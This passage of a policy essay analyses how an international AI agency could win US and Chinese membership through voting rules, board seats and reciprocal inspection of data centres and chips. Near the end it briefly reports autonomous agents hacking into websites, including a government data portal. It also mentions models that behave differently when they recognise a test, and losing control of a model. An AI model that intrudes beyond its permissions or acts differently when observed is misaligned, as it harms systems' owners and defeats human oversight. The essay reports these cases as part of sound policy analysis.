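A new president can quickly cancel a chip licence, but cannot easily take away a board seat that a treaty guarantees. In the joining condition, influence over the rules mainly lowers L, the ground a state expects to lose, because a government that can rewrite or stop a rule has less to fear from it. Under the invented figures, the rival power was 15 short of joining. A vote strong enough to cut its L from 80 to below 65 would close that gap without any offer of chips.

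### What a voice offer contains

The board of an international organisation is the group of member governments that runs it between full meetings. A guaranteed seat lets a state see papers early, argue and trade favours, but not block decisions. To do that, the state needs a blocking vote, which can be a formal veto or a share of the votes so large that the other members cannot reach the required majority without it.

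Much of the practical influence lies in the technical committees, where the chair usually decides whose draft the members start from. Suppose a committee is writing rules for testing models. If it decides which models need testing only by the compute used in training, the rules won't cover a developer that gets its results by running a smaller model for longer. If it requires developers to be able to switch a model off after release, no open-weight model can pass, and several leading Chinese companies would have to change how they release their models. China might well prefer chairing that committee to having an extra vote on the board.

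The sponsors can also offer the headquarters and senior posts. A host country controls the visas. When the United States refused one to Yasser Arafat in 1988, the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. By custom, a European runs the IMF and an American runs the World Bank. Chinese nationals headed the secretariat of the International Civil Aviation Organization from 2015 to 2021 and the International Telecommunication Union from 2015 to 2022. Officials formally owe their loyalty to the organisation, so a post is worth less than a vote, but governments still compete hard for posts.

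### How the IAEA and ICAO reserve places

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing board names the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that includes producing uranium. It then adds the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 of the 35 seats, and the full membership elects the other 22. China got one of the reserved seats in 1984, the year it joined.

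The board has applied this technical-sounding test politically. South Africa held the African seat until 1977, when the board gave it to Egypt because of apartheid, even though Egypt had a much smaller nuclear programme. The reserved seats also carry no veto. Every board member has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides most questions. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, although China and Russia voted against.

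ICAO's members elect a 36-seat council every three years. The 1944 Chicago Convention obliges them to give adequate representation to "states of chief importance in air transport", to the states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and to every major region, but it doesn't guarantee any particular state a seat. Russia lost its seat in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, because it didn't get enough votes. The council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a state that will not follow one can file a notice of difference. This makes losing a vote tolerable, but an AI agency could hardly allow states to opt out of a limit on dangerous training.

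An AI agency would have trouble deciding which states qualify as "most advanced in AI". *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a January 2025 Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, identifies mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. The United States and China would clearly qualify, but states would dispute the other places. If the agency counted chipmaking, as the IAEA counts uranium, the Netherlands and South Korea would have strong claims. So would Taiwan, which Beijing would refuse to seat.

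### Who can block a decision

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares three broad types of voting rule. Unanimity makes joining safe but decisions slow. Majority voting is quick, but powerful states fear being outvoted. Weighted voting, which gives some members more votes, attracts powerful states but worries the others. In the decades after the Second World War, about 45 per cent of international organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting.

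A hypothetical AI agency has a board of twelve members: the United States, China, four other advanced economies (Britain, France, Japan and South Korea) and six developing states. Under the equal rule, each member has one vote and a decision needs eight of the twelve. Under the weighted rule, the United States has 30 votes, China has 20 and each of the others has 5, and a decision needs 75 of the 100 votes.

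| Voting against | Equal votes, 8 of 12 needed | Weighted votes, 75 of 100 needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | passes, 11–1 | blocked, 70–30 |
| China alone | passes, 11–1 | passes, 80–20 |
| United States and China | passes, 10–2 | blocked, 50–50 |
| China and two developing states | passes, 9–3 | blocked, 70–30 |
| United States and the four other advanced economies | blocked, 7–5 | blocked, 50–50 |
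| All six developing states | blocked, 6–6 | blocked, 70–30 |

If votes were equal, the other ten members could impose a rule on the United States and China, the only two that build frontier models at scale. Weighted voting prevents that, but it gives the United States a veto that China lacks. Raising the threshold to 85 of the 100 votes, the share the IMF requires for its biggest decisions, would give China a veto too. Any four of the smaller members could then also block a rule, since their 20 votes would leave only 80.

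Weighting votes strictly by compute would not work. By a 2025 estimate, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance, so it would have about three-quarters of the votes and could pass anything alone.

### The IMF's delayed reform and the Asian bank

In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double its capital and shift more than 6 per cent of quota shares, which largely determine votes, to fast-growing and developing economies. China had the world's second-largest economy but under 4 per cent of the votes, a smaller share than Britain. The reform needed approval from members holding 85 per cent of the votes. The United States held nearly 17 per cent, so the reform could not go ahead without Congress, which approved it only in December 2015. It took effect on 26 January 2016.

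Ten days earlier, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) had opened in Beijing. Xi Jinping had proposed it in October 2013, and 57 countries signed up as founders, including Britain, Germany and France, although Washington had urged its allies to stay out. China took about 26 per cent of the votes. Major decisions need 75 per cent, so China gave itself a veto like the one the United States has at the IMF.

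Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, blamed Congress in 2015 for pushing China towards setting up its own bank. The political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues more generally in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) that rising states can bargain harder in fields where they could credibly go elsewhere, and that newcomers can enter development lending fairly easily.

The timing only partly fits Bernanke's account. A Chinese research institute suggested an Asian infrastructure bank in April 2009, before the IMF deal that Congress later delayed. The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and does not finance railways, so a larger quota would not have served the AIIB's purpose. A more relevant grievance was China's share of votes at the Asian Development Bank, which was less than half of Japan's. In *China Challenges Global Governance?*, Shahar Hameiri and Lee Jones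 (2018) put more weight on China's competing state banks and companies, whose overseas lending is far larger than the AIIB's. In *The Evolution of China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, Jeffrey Wilson (2019) argues that Beijing first planned to challenge the existing order, then softened the plan to attract members.

The delay in IMF reform probably did more to win sympathy for the bank than to bring about its creation. Once the bank existed, the reform did not lead China to give it up, and China remained an active member of both institutions. An offer of a board seat to head off a rival AI organisation needed to come before July 2026.

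### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country formally announced membership until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai (Reuters, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*). They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African states. Indonesia and Pakistan also signed (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). No G7 or EU country did (The Business Times, *Waico*). Eight more governments, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Yicai, 2026).

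The agreement takes effect after three states ratify it. China's legislature voted for it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's prime minister then signed a decree accepting it, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026). It is unclear whether a third state has ratified it. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) reports that the treaty entered into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree and may have confused the two. Members have already met in Beijing for what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls a first summit.

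WAICO is not an AI agency in the sense used here. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed its agreement article by article. WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions are matching supply with demand among members, building skills, coordinating rules and technical standards, and supporting joint research and open-source work, but not inspection, licensing or penalties. He thinks it could still adopt binding principles later without a new treaty.

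Its voting rules are more egalitarian than the AIIB's. A council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the members. With 38 members, the quorum is 26 and 18 votes could carry a decision, which is less than half the membership. (For the original 29 members the figures are 20 and 14; Magliveras gives 13 instead of 14, which is just short of two-thirds.) He describes no reserved seats or weighted votes, so China and Dominica would have equal formal voting power.

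China has the headquarters instead, and far more AI capability than any other member. It could be generous about votes because a council that cannot inspect anyone has little power to hurt it. By contrast, Beijing kept a veto at the AIIB, where members vote on how to spend its money.

### Whether China or Washington would want the seat

WAICO already gives China much of what it would gain from a say in another agency, including a headquarters in Shanghai, a platform among developing states and a place to promote its technical standards. So a seat in one is worth less to Beijing than it was in 2024. But WAICO cannot give China a vote on rules that bind OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and China might concede a good deal to get one. Its record suggests it would belong to both WAICO and the new agency, as it belongs to both the IMF and the AIIB.

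The seat would be worth little to China if the agency started with American allies and left the United States free to ignore it, or if those allies could outvote China every time. On the hypothetical board with equal votes, China would need four partners to block a decision, and it would have to find nearly all of them among the six developing states. A serious offer to Beijing therefore needs American membership and either a blocking vote for China or a rule that gives its friends one.

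There is less reason to think that a say in the rules would persuade the United States to join. The Trump administration objects more to having a global regulator at all than to how much influence it would have there. The United States strongly objected even to a 40-member scientific panel on AI with no regulatory powers, which the UN General Assembly approved in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

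The United States has stayed out of an international body that reserved a seat for it before. In 1994 negotiators rewrote the rules of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, to meet American objections. They guaranteed a council seat to the state with the largest economy when the Law of the Sea Convention took effect, which could only mean the United States. They also split the council into chambers, and a majority in any one of them can stop a decision. The lack of weighted voting, which Forethought blames for America's absence, is probably part of the reason, but the new rules came fairly close to a blocking vote and the Senate has still not approved the convention. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law instead.

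Intelsat, the satellite communications body founded in 1964, is the more encouraging precedent. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the system alone but wanted the prestige of an international organisation. Under the interim rules, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could get without Europe. It therefore had a veto and, after the delay, something close to control. A future US administration might accept similar terms, but China would not.

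Washington may eventually have reason to seek a say in WAICO's rules, to protect American companies. The Business Times' commentary argues that WAICO could shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. If its members wrote common standards into their public purchasing, American companies selling to those governments would have to meet rules that Washington had no part in drafting. WAICO's council can admit non-member states as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, but the current White House is unlikely to request observer status.

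### Reserved seats against equal votes

Each board seat reserved for a rival AI power makes the board less appealing to states without one. Developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, and they still complain that the IMF and the World Bank underrepresent them. In October, China's foreign ministry called for concrete steps to increase developing countries' representation and voice, according to Xinhua's *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak*. If the United States proposed permanent great-power seats, Beijing could easily object in public on developing countries' behalf, even if it privately wanted one of the seats.

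Dennis and colleagues recommend that low- and middle-income countries be represented wherever governments make decisions about AI, including decisions about risk. They point out that most nations may come to depend on foreign AI systems while having little influence over how companies build them. Their recommendation does not amount to a call for equal votes. Some existing bodies combine wide representation with special protection for the states that matter most. For example, the Montreal Protocol's fund has seven developing and seven developed countries on its committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group.

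The hypothetical board could keep equal votes but require eight of the twelve, including at least four of the six advanced members and four of the six developing ones. Three developing states could then block a decision, and so could the United States with two other advanced economies. Each great power could probably find enough partners to do this, so both would have close to a veto without being named in the treaty. The drawback is that anyone who wanted to stop a rule would need to win over only three small governments.

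Equal votes matter most to developing states when the agency decides who gets its compute and training funds. The exact compute threshold hardly affects them. The agency could use the double majority for its budget and give capable states more weight on technical limits.

### Slower rules and shared secrets

Giving states a say in the rules costs almost nothing, and sponsors can do it on the day the treaty takes effect, so p is close to 1. Congress could delay the IMF reform for five years because the IMF already existed, but a state joining a new agency can insist on its seat before it signs. Such terms are hard to change later, for better or worse. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the IAEA's board to 43 seats still lacked the necessary acceptances 25 years later. But a treaty cannot guarantee that the other powers will stay. If the United States withdrew, China would keep its vote in an agency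 that no longer restrained its main competitor.

The larger drawback of vetoes is weaker rules. Suppose a veto cuts the rival power's L from 80 to 50. If the rules stay as strong as before, the power joins, with gains of 75 against losses of 60. But if both powers use their vetoes to protect their own laboratories, the safety benefit S might halve to 20. The gains then fall to 55, below the losses of 60, and the power stays out. Vetoes also slow decisions, which would be a problem for an AI agency because it would have to revise its compute thresholds often. Forethought cites a survey in which people working at international organisations thought consensus rules made it harder to solve problems.

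Sponsors could limit the damage from vetoes by letting a power block new rules but not the enforcement of existing ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model. If one member demands a surprise inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, so the accused state cannot stop it alone.

A board that judges violations also has to see evidence. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran routinely reach journalists within hours of going to the board. An AI agency's reports could contain the size and location of a country's data centres, the weak points in a laboratory's security, or the method a tester used to get a model to help with a pathogen. Inspectors could keep the raw findings and give the board only a verdict and a short summary. That would be enough for routine cases, but a board about to declare the United States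 in violation would want proof, and China, as a board member, would see it.

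## Inspection that binds both sides equally

A Chinese seat on the agency's board would let Beijing see evidence from American data centres and Washington see evidence from Chinese ones, which neither government can get by asking. Under reciprocal verification, each party accepts the same checks that it asks of the other. Two rivals who suspect each other of secretly training dangerous models might value this more than chips or votes.

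### What a check on a rival is worth

Suppose two rivals promise to stop a dangerous kind of training. In invented figures, each gains 40 if both keep the promise. If one keeps it while the other secretly carries on, the honest one loses 120. If neither holds back, call the result zero. A government that puts the chance of its rival complying at r gains from restraint only if

r × 40 > (1 − r) × 120

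which requires r above 0.75. A government that trusts its rival at 0.6 will keep racing, even though both would be better off stopping. Now add inspections that catch a violation with probability d, early enough for the honest side to resume its own work and avoid the loss. The condition becomes

r × 40 > (1 − r) × (1 − d) × 120

At r = 0.6, this holds once d passes 0.5, so inspectors need to catch only slightly more than half of all violations. The fear of getting caught probably raises r as well.

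Inspection increases the safety term S in the joining condition. If it raised the effect of joining on other states' restraint from 0.4 to above 0.55, the rival power's S would rise from 40 to above 55. That would close its gap of 15, as long as hosting inspectors did not raise its costs by as much.

A developing state such as Malawi would gain very little from mutual inspection, because the agency would inspect the United States and China whether or not Malawi joined, and Malawi could read the findings. It also has no AI programme to slow down while it waits to see what others do. A middle-income country that hosts foreign data centres would have to admit inspectors, and the right to inspect others would not make it any safer. Countries with companies trying to catch up, such as France and South Korea, would gain more than these states but less than the United States and China.

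### From declared sites to sealed tests

Verification would probably start with each government declaring its data centres above a set size, with their owners, locations, power supply and chips. Other states can check large sites from outside. An Nvidia H200 chip draws up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that with its share of servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Satellite photographs show the substations and cooling plant for a site like that. A thousand chips need about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use, so other states can learn much less about small sites from outside.

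Inspectors would count chips next, which they could do by comparing the serial numbers in a data centre with the manufacturer's and seller's records. This works best for new chips, because so few companies make them. Older chips are harder to check, and smuggled ones are diplomatically awkward, because China would be admitting to the smuggling if it declared them. Negotiators would probably have to agree on an amnesty. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories, or they would miss Huawei's output.

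*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft for a treaty led by the United States and China. It combines these records with intelligence gathering, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a site it suspects.

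On a visit, inspectors could count racks, install cameras and seals, and check how the chips are connected, since a large training run needs much denser connections than most commercial services. None of this requires new technology, though no treaty yet gives inspectors the right to do it.

It is harder to find out what the chips have been calculating. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A run at the upper limit therefore takes

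10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days.

That is a thousand chips for a month, or ten thousand for three days. A run at the lower limit takes about ten chips for a month. Inspectors could plausibly watch every site with thousands of chips, but not every room with ten. This is a strong reason for the draft's plan to gather existing chips into monitored facilities, though that would be far more intrusive than visits.

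Training records could fill part of the gap. A developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training, along with the data it used in between. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that a checker pick some of those intervals, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. Repeating a small random share of the run takes little computing power compared with the full run. But the checker needs the data and the model, and no company would hand those to a rival's inspectors.

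Several methods are meant to confirm a claim without revealing the model. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file. Programmers have used hashes to check files for decades. A developer could give the agency the hash of the model that passed its tests. The developer's staff could later recalculate the hash of the model in use, with inspectors watching, to show that it matches.

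Testing a secret model with secret questions requires more safeguards. Recent Nvidia chips have a sealed mode in which the machine's owner cannot read what is running, and the chip signs a statement of which program it ran. The agency could run its questions on the developer's model inside the chip, which would release only the score. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a small public model. However, China is unlikely to trust a sealed chip made by Nvidia, and Washington would not trust one made by Huawei.

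The two governments could instead design a device together. Britain and Norway did something similar for nuclear warheads, developing an instrument that measures the radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or red light. The equivalent for AI would be a monitoring box attached to a rack of chips. Mathematical proofs can also show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing anything about the inputs, but for now they require so much extra computing that they suit only small models.

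| Check | What it would confirm | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations compared with satellite and power data | Where the large sites are | Usable now |
| Serial numbers and sales records | How many chips each site holds | Usable now for new chips, patchy for old ones |
| Visits, seals and cameras | That a site matches its declaration | Usable now, never agreed for AI |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Usable now, but depends on legal protection |
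| Repeating parts of a training run | That the records are true | Research |
| Sealed tests on commercial chips | A model's test score | Small trials |
| Jointly built monitoring devices | What the chips are doing | Research |
| Mathematical proofs | That a calculation was correct | Research, except for small models |

Two other 2025 studies support roughly this division. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three layers that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They think the layers together could eventually let states verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also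 consider verification feasible for several kinds of agreement if governments invest in the research.

The layers of inspection that rely on people are more available, but they bind the two sides less equally than they appear to. An American engineer who reported a secret project to the agency might lose their career, while a Chinese engineer could face an espionage charge.

### Equal rules or equal numbers

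"The same checks for both sides" can mean two different things when one side is much larger. By the 2025 estimate of supercomputers, the United States has about five times China's AI computing performance. Suppose State A has 250 large data centres and State B has 50, inspectors choose sites at random, and one site in each country is breaking the rules.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | 250 | 50 |
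| **Equal numbers: ten visits a year** | | |
| Chance of visiting the guilty site in a year | 4% | 20% |
| Chance within five years | 18% | 67% |
| **Equal rates: one site in five each year** | | |
| Visits a year | 50 | 10 |
| Chance of visiting the guilty site in a year | 20% | 20% |
| Chance within five years | 67% | 67% |

If A has five times as many sites as B and each side receives the same number of inspections, a site that breaks the rules is five times as likely to be visited in a given year if it is in B, so A learns far more about B than B learns about A. Inspecting the same share of sites on each side gives both the same assurance, but A then hosts five times as many foreign inspectors. If A were the United States and B were China, Washington would call equal numbers fair and Beijing would call equal rates fair, each with some justification.

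A rule could set the assurance instead of the visits. Suppose the agency wants a 95 per cent chance of finding any forbidden run that uses 10,000 chips, and its inspectors can check what randomly chosen chips are doing. If a share f of a country's chips is in the forbidden run, the number of chips to check is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

In a country with one million chips, f is 1 per cent and n is about 300. In a country with five million, f is 0.2 per cent and n is about 1,500. The larger programme therefore gets about five times as many checks, for a reason both governments can calculate for themselves. These checks depend on a reliable list of all the chips and on inspection methods that are still being researched.

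Equal limits can also affect countries unequally. If training is capped at the same number of FLOP for everyone, the country that is ahead loses more, because it gives up its lead. Scher and colleagues count the lost American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Inspection may therefore be easier to agree on than the limit it is supposed to check.

### American and British reactors under safeguards

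Unequal inspection nearly kept some of the most important members out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft let five states keep nuclear weapons and required IAEA safeguards only in the others. West Germany and Japan expected to compete with American and British companies in selling reactors and fuel, and their industries feared that inspectors would cause delays and extra costs and would pass trade secrets to competitors who were not inspected.

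On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would let the IAEA apply safeguards to all US nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would refuse for itself. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

The British agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in December 1980, after West Germany had ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The IAEA may pick plants from a list that each government supplies, but it inspects only a few because its budget is tight and it has little reason to watch civil reactors in a country that is allowed to have nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan also won other concessions. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, kept its own inspectors, and Japan secured comparably favourable treatment.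 The offers probably helped persuade both countries to join, but it is hard to say how much.

An American promise to open commercial data centres would similarly help with France, Japan or South Korea, whose companies would resent inspections that their American competitors escaped. It would also be fairly cheap, because the agency could inspect just a handful of sites. It would do much less for China. The 1967 offers were meant to share a commercial burden, so they left out military plants and gave nobody assurance about American weapons. China would want that kind of assurance about AI.

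### Thirteen years at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 is a closer model for rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The same rule applied to both, so the Soviet Union, which had more of these missiles, gave up 1,846 and the United States 846.

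Each side had the same quota of short-notice inspections, 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The Soviet Union had several times as many missile sites as the United States, so a typical American site was more likely to be inspected.

The treaty also allowed each side to station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one factory. The Americans chose Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. Inspectors watched the gate day and night, measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and could have a limited number of missile canisters opened each year. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. They had the same rights there, though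 there was less to find. The inspectors stayed for 13 years, until the end of May 2001.

Permanent monitoring at a factory gate settled one narrow question without giving inspectors free access to the factory. An AI equivalent might put inspectors outside a large data centre or chip factory to count what goes in and out. But unlike a missile, which is large and has to leave by road, a trained model can leave through a cable, so monitors at the gate could verify hardware but not models.

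The negotiations also showed how much a government's willingness to accept inspection depends on who is inspecting. For years Washington had demanded very intrusive inspections, partly because it expected Moscow to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted them in principle in 1987, American intelligence agencies and defence contractors began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their buildings, and the administration withdrew its demand for inspections anywhere at any time.

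The United States announced in 2014 that Russia had tested a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and it left the treaty in 2019. The inspection rights had expired more than a decade earlier, and the evidence came from American intelligence. An AI agreement whose inspections expire would have the same weakness, and chips and models change much faster than missiles did.

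### Whether China would accept inspectors

McGuire, who would rather tighten chip controls than bargain with them, thinks China would not agree to meaningful limits and would probably break them if it did. He says Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe concessions to Washington helped bring down the Soviet Union. In 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on a hotline and on limiting nuclear tests. McGuire believes the fright made those agreements possible, and China had no equivalent crisis. He adds that any AI deal would be "impossible to verify".

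McGuire doesn't explain why verification is impossible, and his own strategy assumes it isn't entirely impossible. He expects China to comply with a deal made under maximum pressure because it would fear detection by superior American AI. If American intelligence could detect violations then, inspectors with access to the sites should be able to add something now. Most verification researchers would disagree that verification is impossible, but their case depends on the rule being verified. Existing methods could verify a rule about the number and location of large chip clusters, but verifying a rule about what those clusters compute depends on technology that nobody has tested against a determined state. McGuire is closer to being right about rules on what clusters compute. Scher and colleagues also warn that delay could make monitoring harder, as hardware spreads and supply chains become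 less concentrated.

China's record with inspectors is mixed, but it has accepted several kinds of inspection. It signed a voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1988, and in 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information. IAEA inspectors have worked at a Chinese enrichment plant built with Russian centrifuges. China also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention at the start, and inspectors have visited its chemical industry hundreds of times. In 1997 it signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that limited troops within 100 kilometres of their borders and allowed reciprocal military inspections.

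China has, however, made repeated promises about missile exports that nobody inspected, and it has pulled back from openness several times. It stopped reporting its civil plutonium stocks to the IAEA around 2017. In 2021 it withheld raw data on early Covid-19 cases from a World Health Organization team and then rejected the organisation's plan for a second phase of investigation. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

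China tends to accept inspection when many states face it together or when its own forces roughly match the other side's. It refuses when it is much weaker and thinks secrecy protects it, as with its nuclear arsenal, which is a fraction the size of America's. AI could fit either case. McGuire puts China eight months behind, and its gap in compute is much larger. But top Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmarks by only about 3 per cent in October 2026, down from 15 per cent early in the year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If Chinese leaders come to believe they have caught up, equal rules should look better to them and probably worse to Washington.

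McGuire also predicted that nuclear launch decisions would remain the only military use of AI that the two countries agreed to restrict. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in all major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is weak evidence against McGuire's prediction because the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, as VOA reported, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

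### The warning channel and the testing talks

The two governments have made more progress on the warning channel they announced in September, which would let either side quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models. Such an incident is easy to imagine, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if agents like these got into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and that it is unclear how Washington would prove otherwise.

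Much of the channel is still undefined. The same article quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether an "incident" includes a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

One side can close a hotline during a dispute, when a misunderstanding is most dangerous. Beijing suspended one with Washington in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A separate group of defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on crisis communication.

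The dialogue would also cover testing. China Daily reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at a Brookings Institution event in October, suggested topics such as the risk of losing control of a model, models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build an enclosure that contains a model. He thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding restraints. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", beginning with incidents that are already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data.

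Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, wants the dialogue to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a step towards an agency, because inspectors need a rule to check developers against. The two governments have no shared rule, agreed test or common way of counting chips, and neither has declared its data centres to the other.

The dialogue also grew out of trade negotiations, and Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported in November that the second round would take place on the 27th and that officials were preparing it within the same trade framework. Bessent has authority to bargain, but nuclear inspection required weapons scientists, and AI inspection would require engineers with similar standing.

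A joint trial would be a sensible next step. In 1988, before ratifying their treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure an explosion at their test sites in Nevada and Semipalatinsk. Each government learned how the other's instruments worked and what a visitor could see of its own secrets. The United States and China could run a similar trial by each opening one commercial data centre to the other's inspectors, choosing sites where nothing sensitive runs. China has at least endorsed the principle of reciprocity. Its foreign ministry says it wants a relationship with the United States based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

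### What inspection would expose

The missile factory that inspectors watched at Votkinsk had one customer, whereas a commercial data centre may serve thousands, including banks, hospitals and government departments. Inspectors would have to learn what the machines were doing without learning whose data they held. They could also pick up training methods worth billions. Inspection would spread dangerous capabilities much less than selling chips would, but a leaked set of model weights could immediately undo that advantage. Until sealed testing is reliable, the agency would be safer checking hardware and leaving models on their owners' machines.

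Military sites are the hardest problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment and switch off screens while inspectors confirm a specific point. That could work for counting chips but would work badly for finding out what they compute. Exempting military sites, as the 1967 offers did, would leave a lot of computing power uninspected. If each side could keep 20,000 H200s out of sight, those chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half at the rate used above, so a limit that low could not be verified. They would take about five months to reach 10²⁶. An exemption therefore has to be small compared with the limit, or the limit has to be high.

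Inspection needs less trust than chip relief because it is reciprocal. If Washington turns away an inspector, Beijing can do the same the next day, so neither side gives up much before it gets something in return. The p in the joining condition can therefore start high. But a dispute over something else could end the inspections just as quickly.

It also depends on lawmakers. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. The INF Treaty passed by 93 votes to 5, but the Senate did not approve the agreement that resulted from the much less contentious 1967 offer until 1980. Even after ratification, domestic law can weaken an agreement. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples abroad for analysis. Critics pointed out that other governments could claim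 the same rights. Inspecting private data centres would raise constitutional questions about searches without a warrant.

China's legislature would approve whatever the leadership had already decided, but the leadership could reverse the decision just as easily. Chinese law would also need to change. The counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, covers data related to national security, so an operator who opened its records to a foreign inspector could be breaking it. Each government would have to change its law before it could keep its promise, and each would probably wait for the other to go first.

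## Compute for developing states

Malawi would gain almost nothing from mutual inspection, but it could use computing time. A university there could adapt an existing model to Chichewa, and its weather service could run its own forecasts. Both jobs need far less computing power than a frontier data centre provides, so an AI agency could fund them at low cost. However, so small a gift may not persuade a government to join.

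### What a modest amount of compute can do

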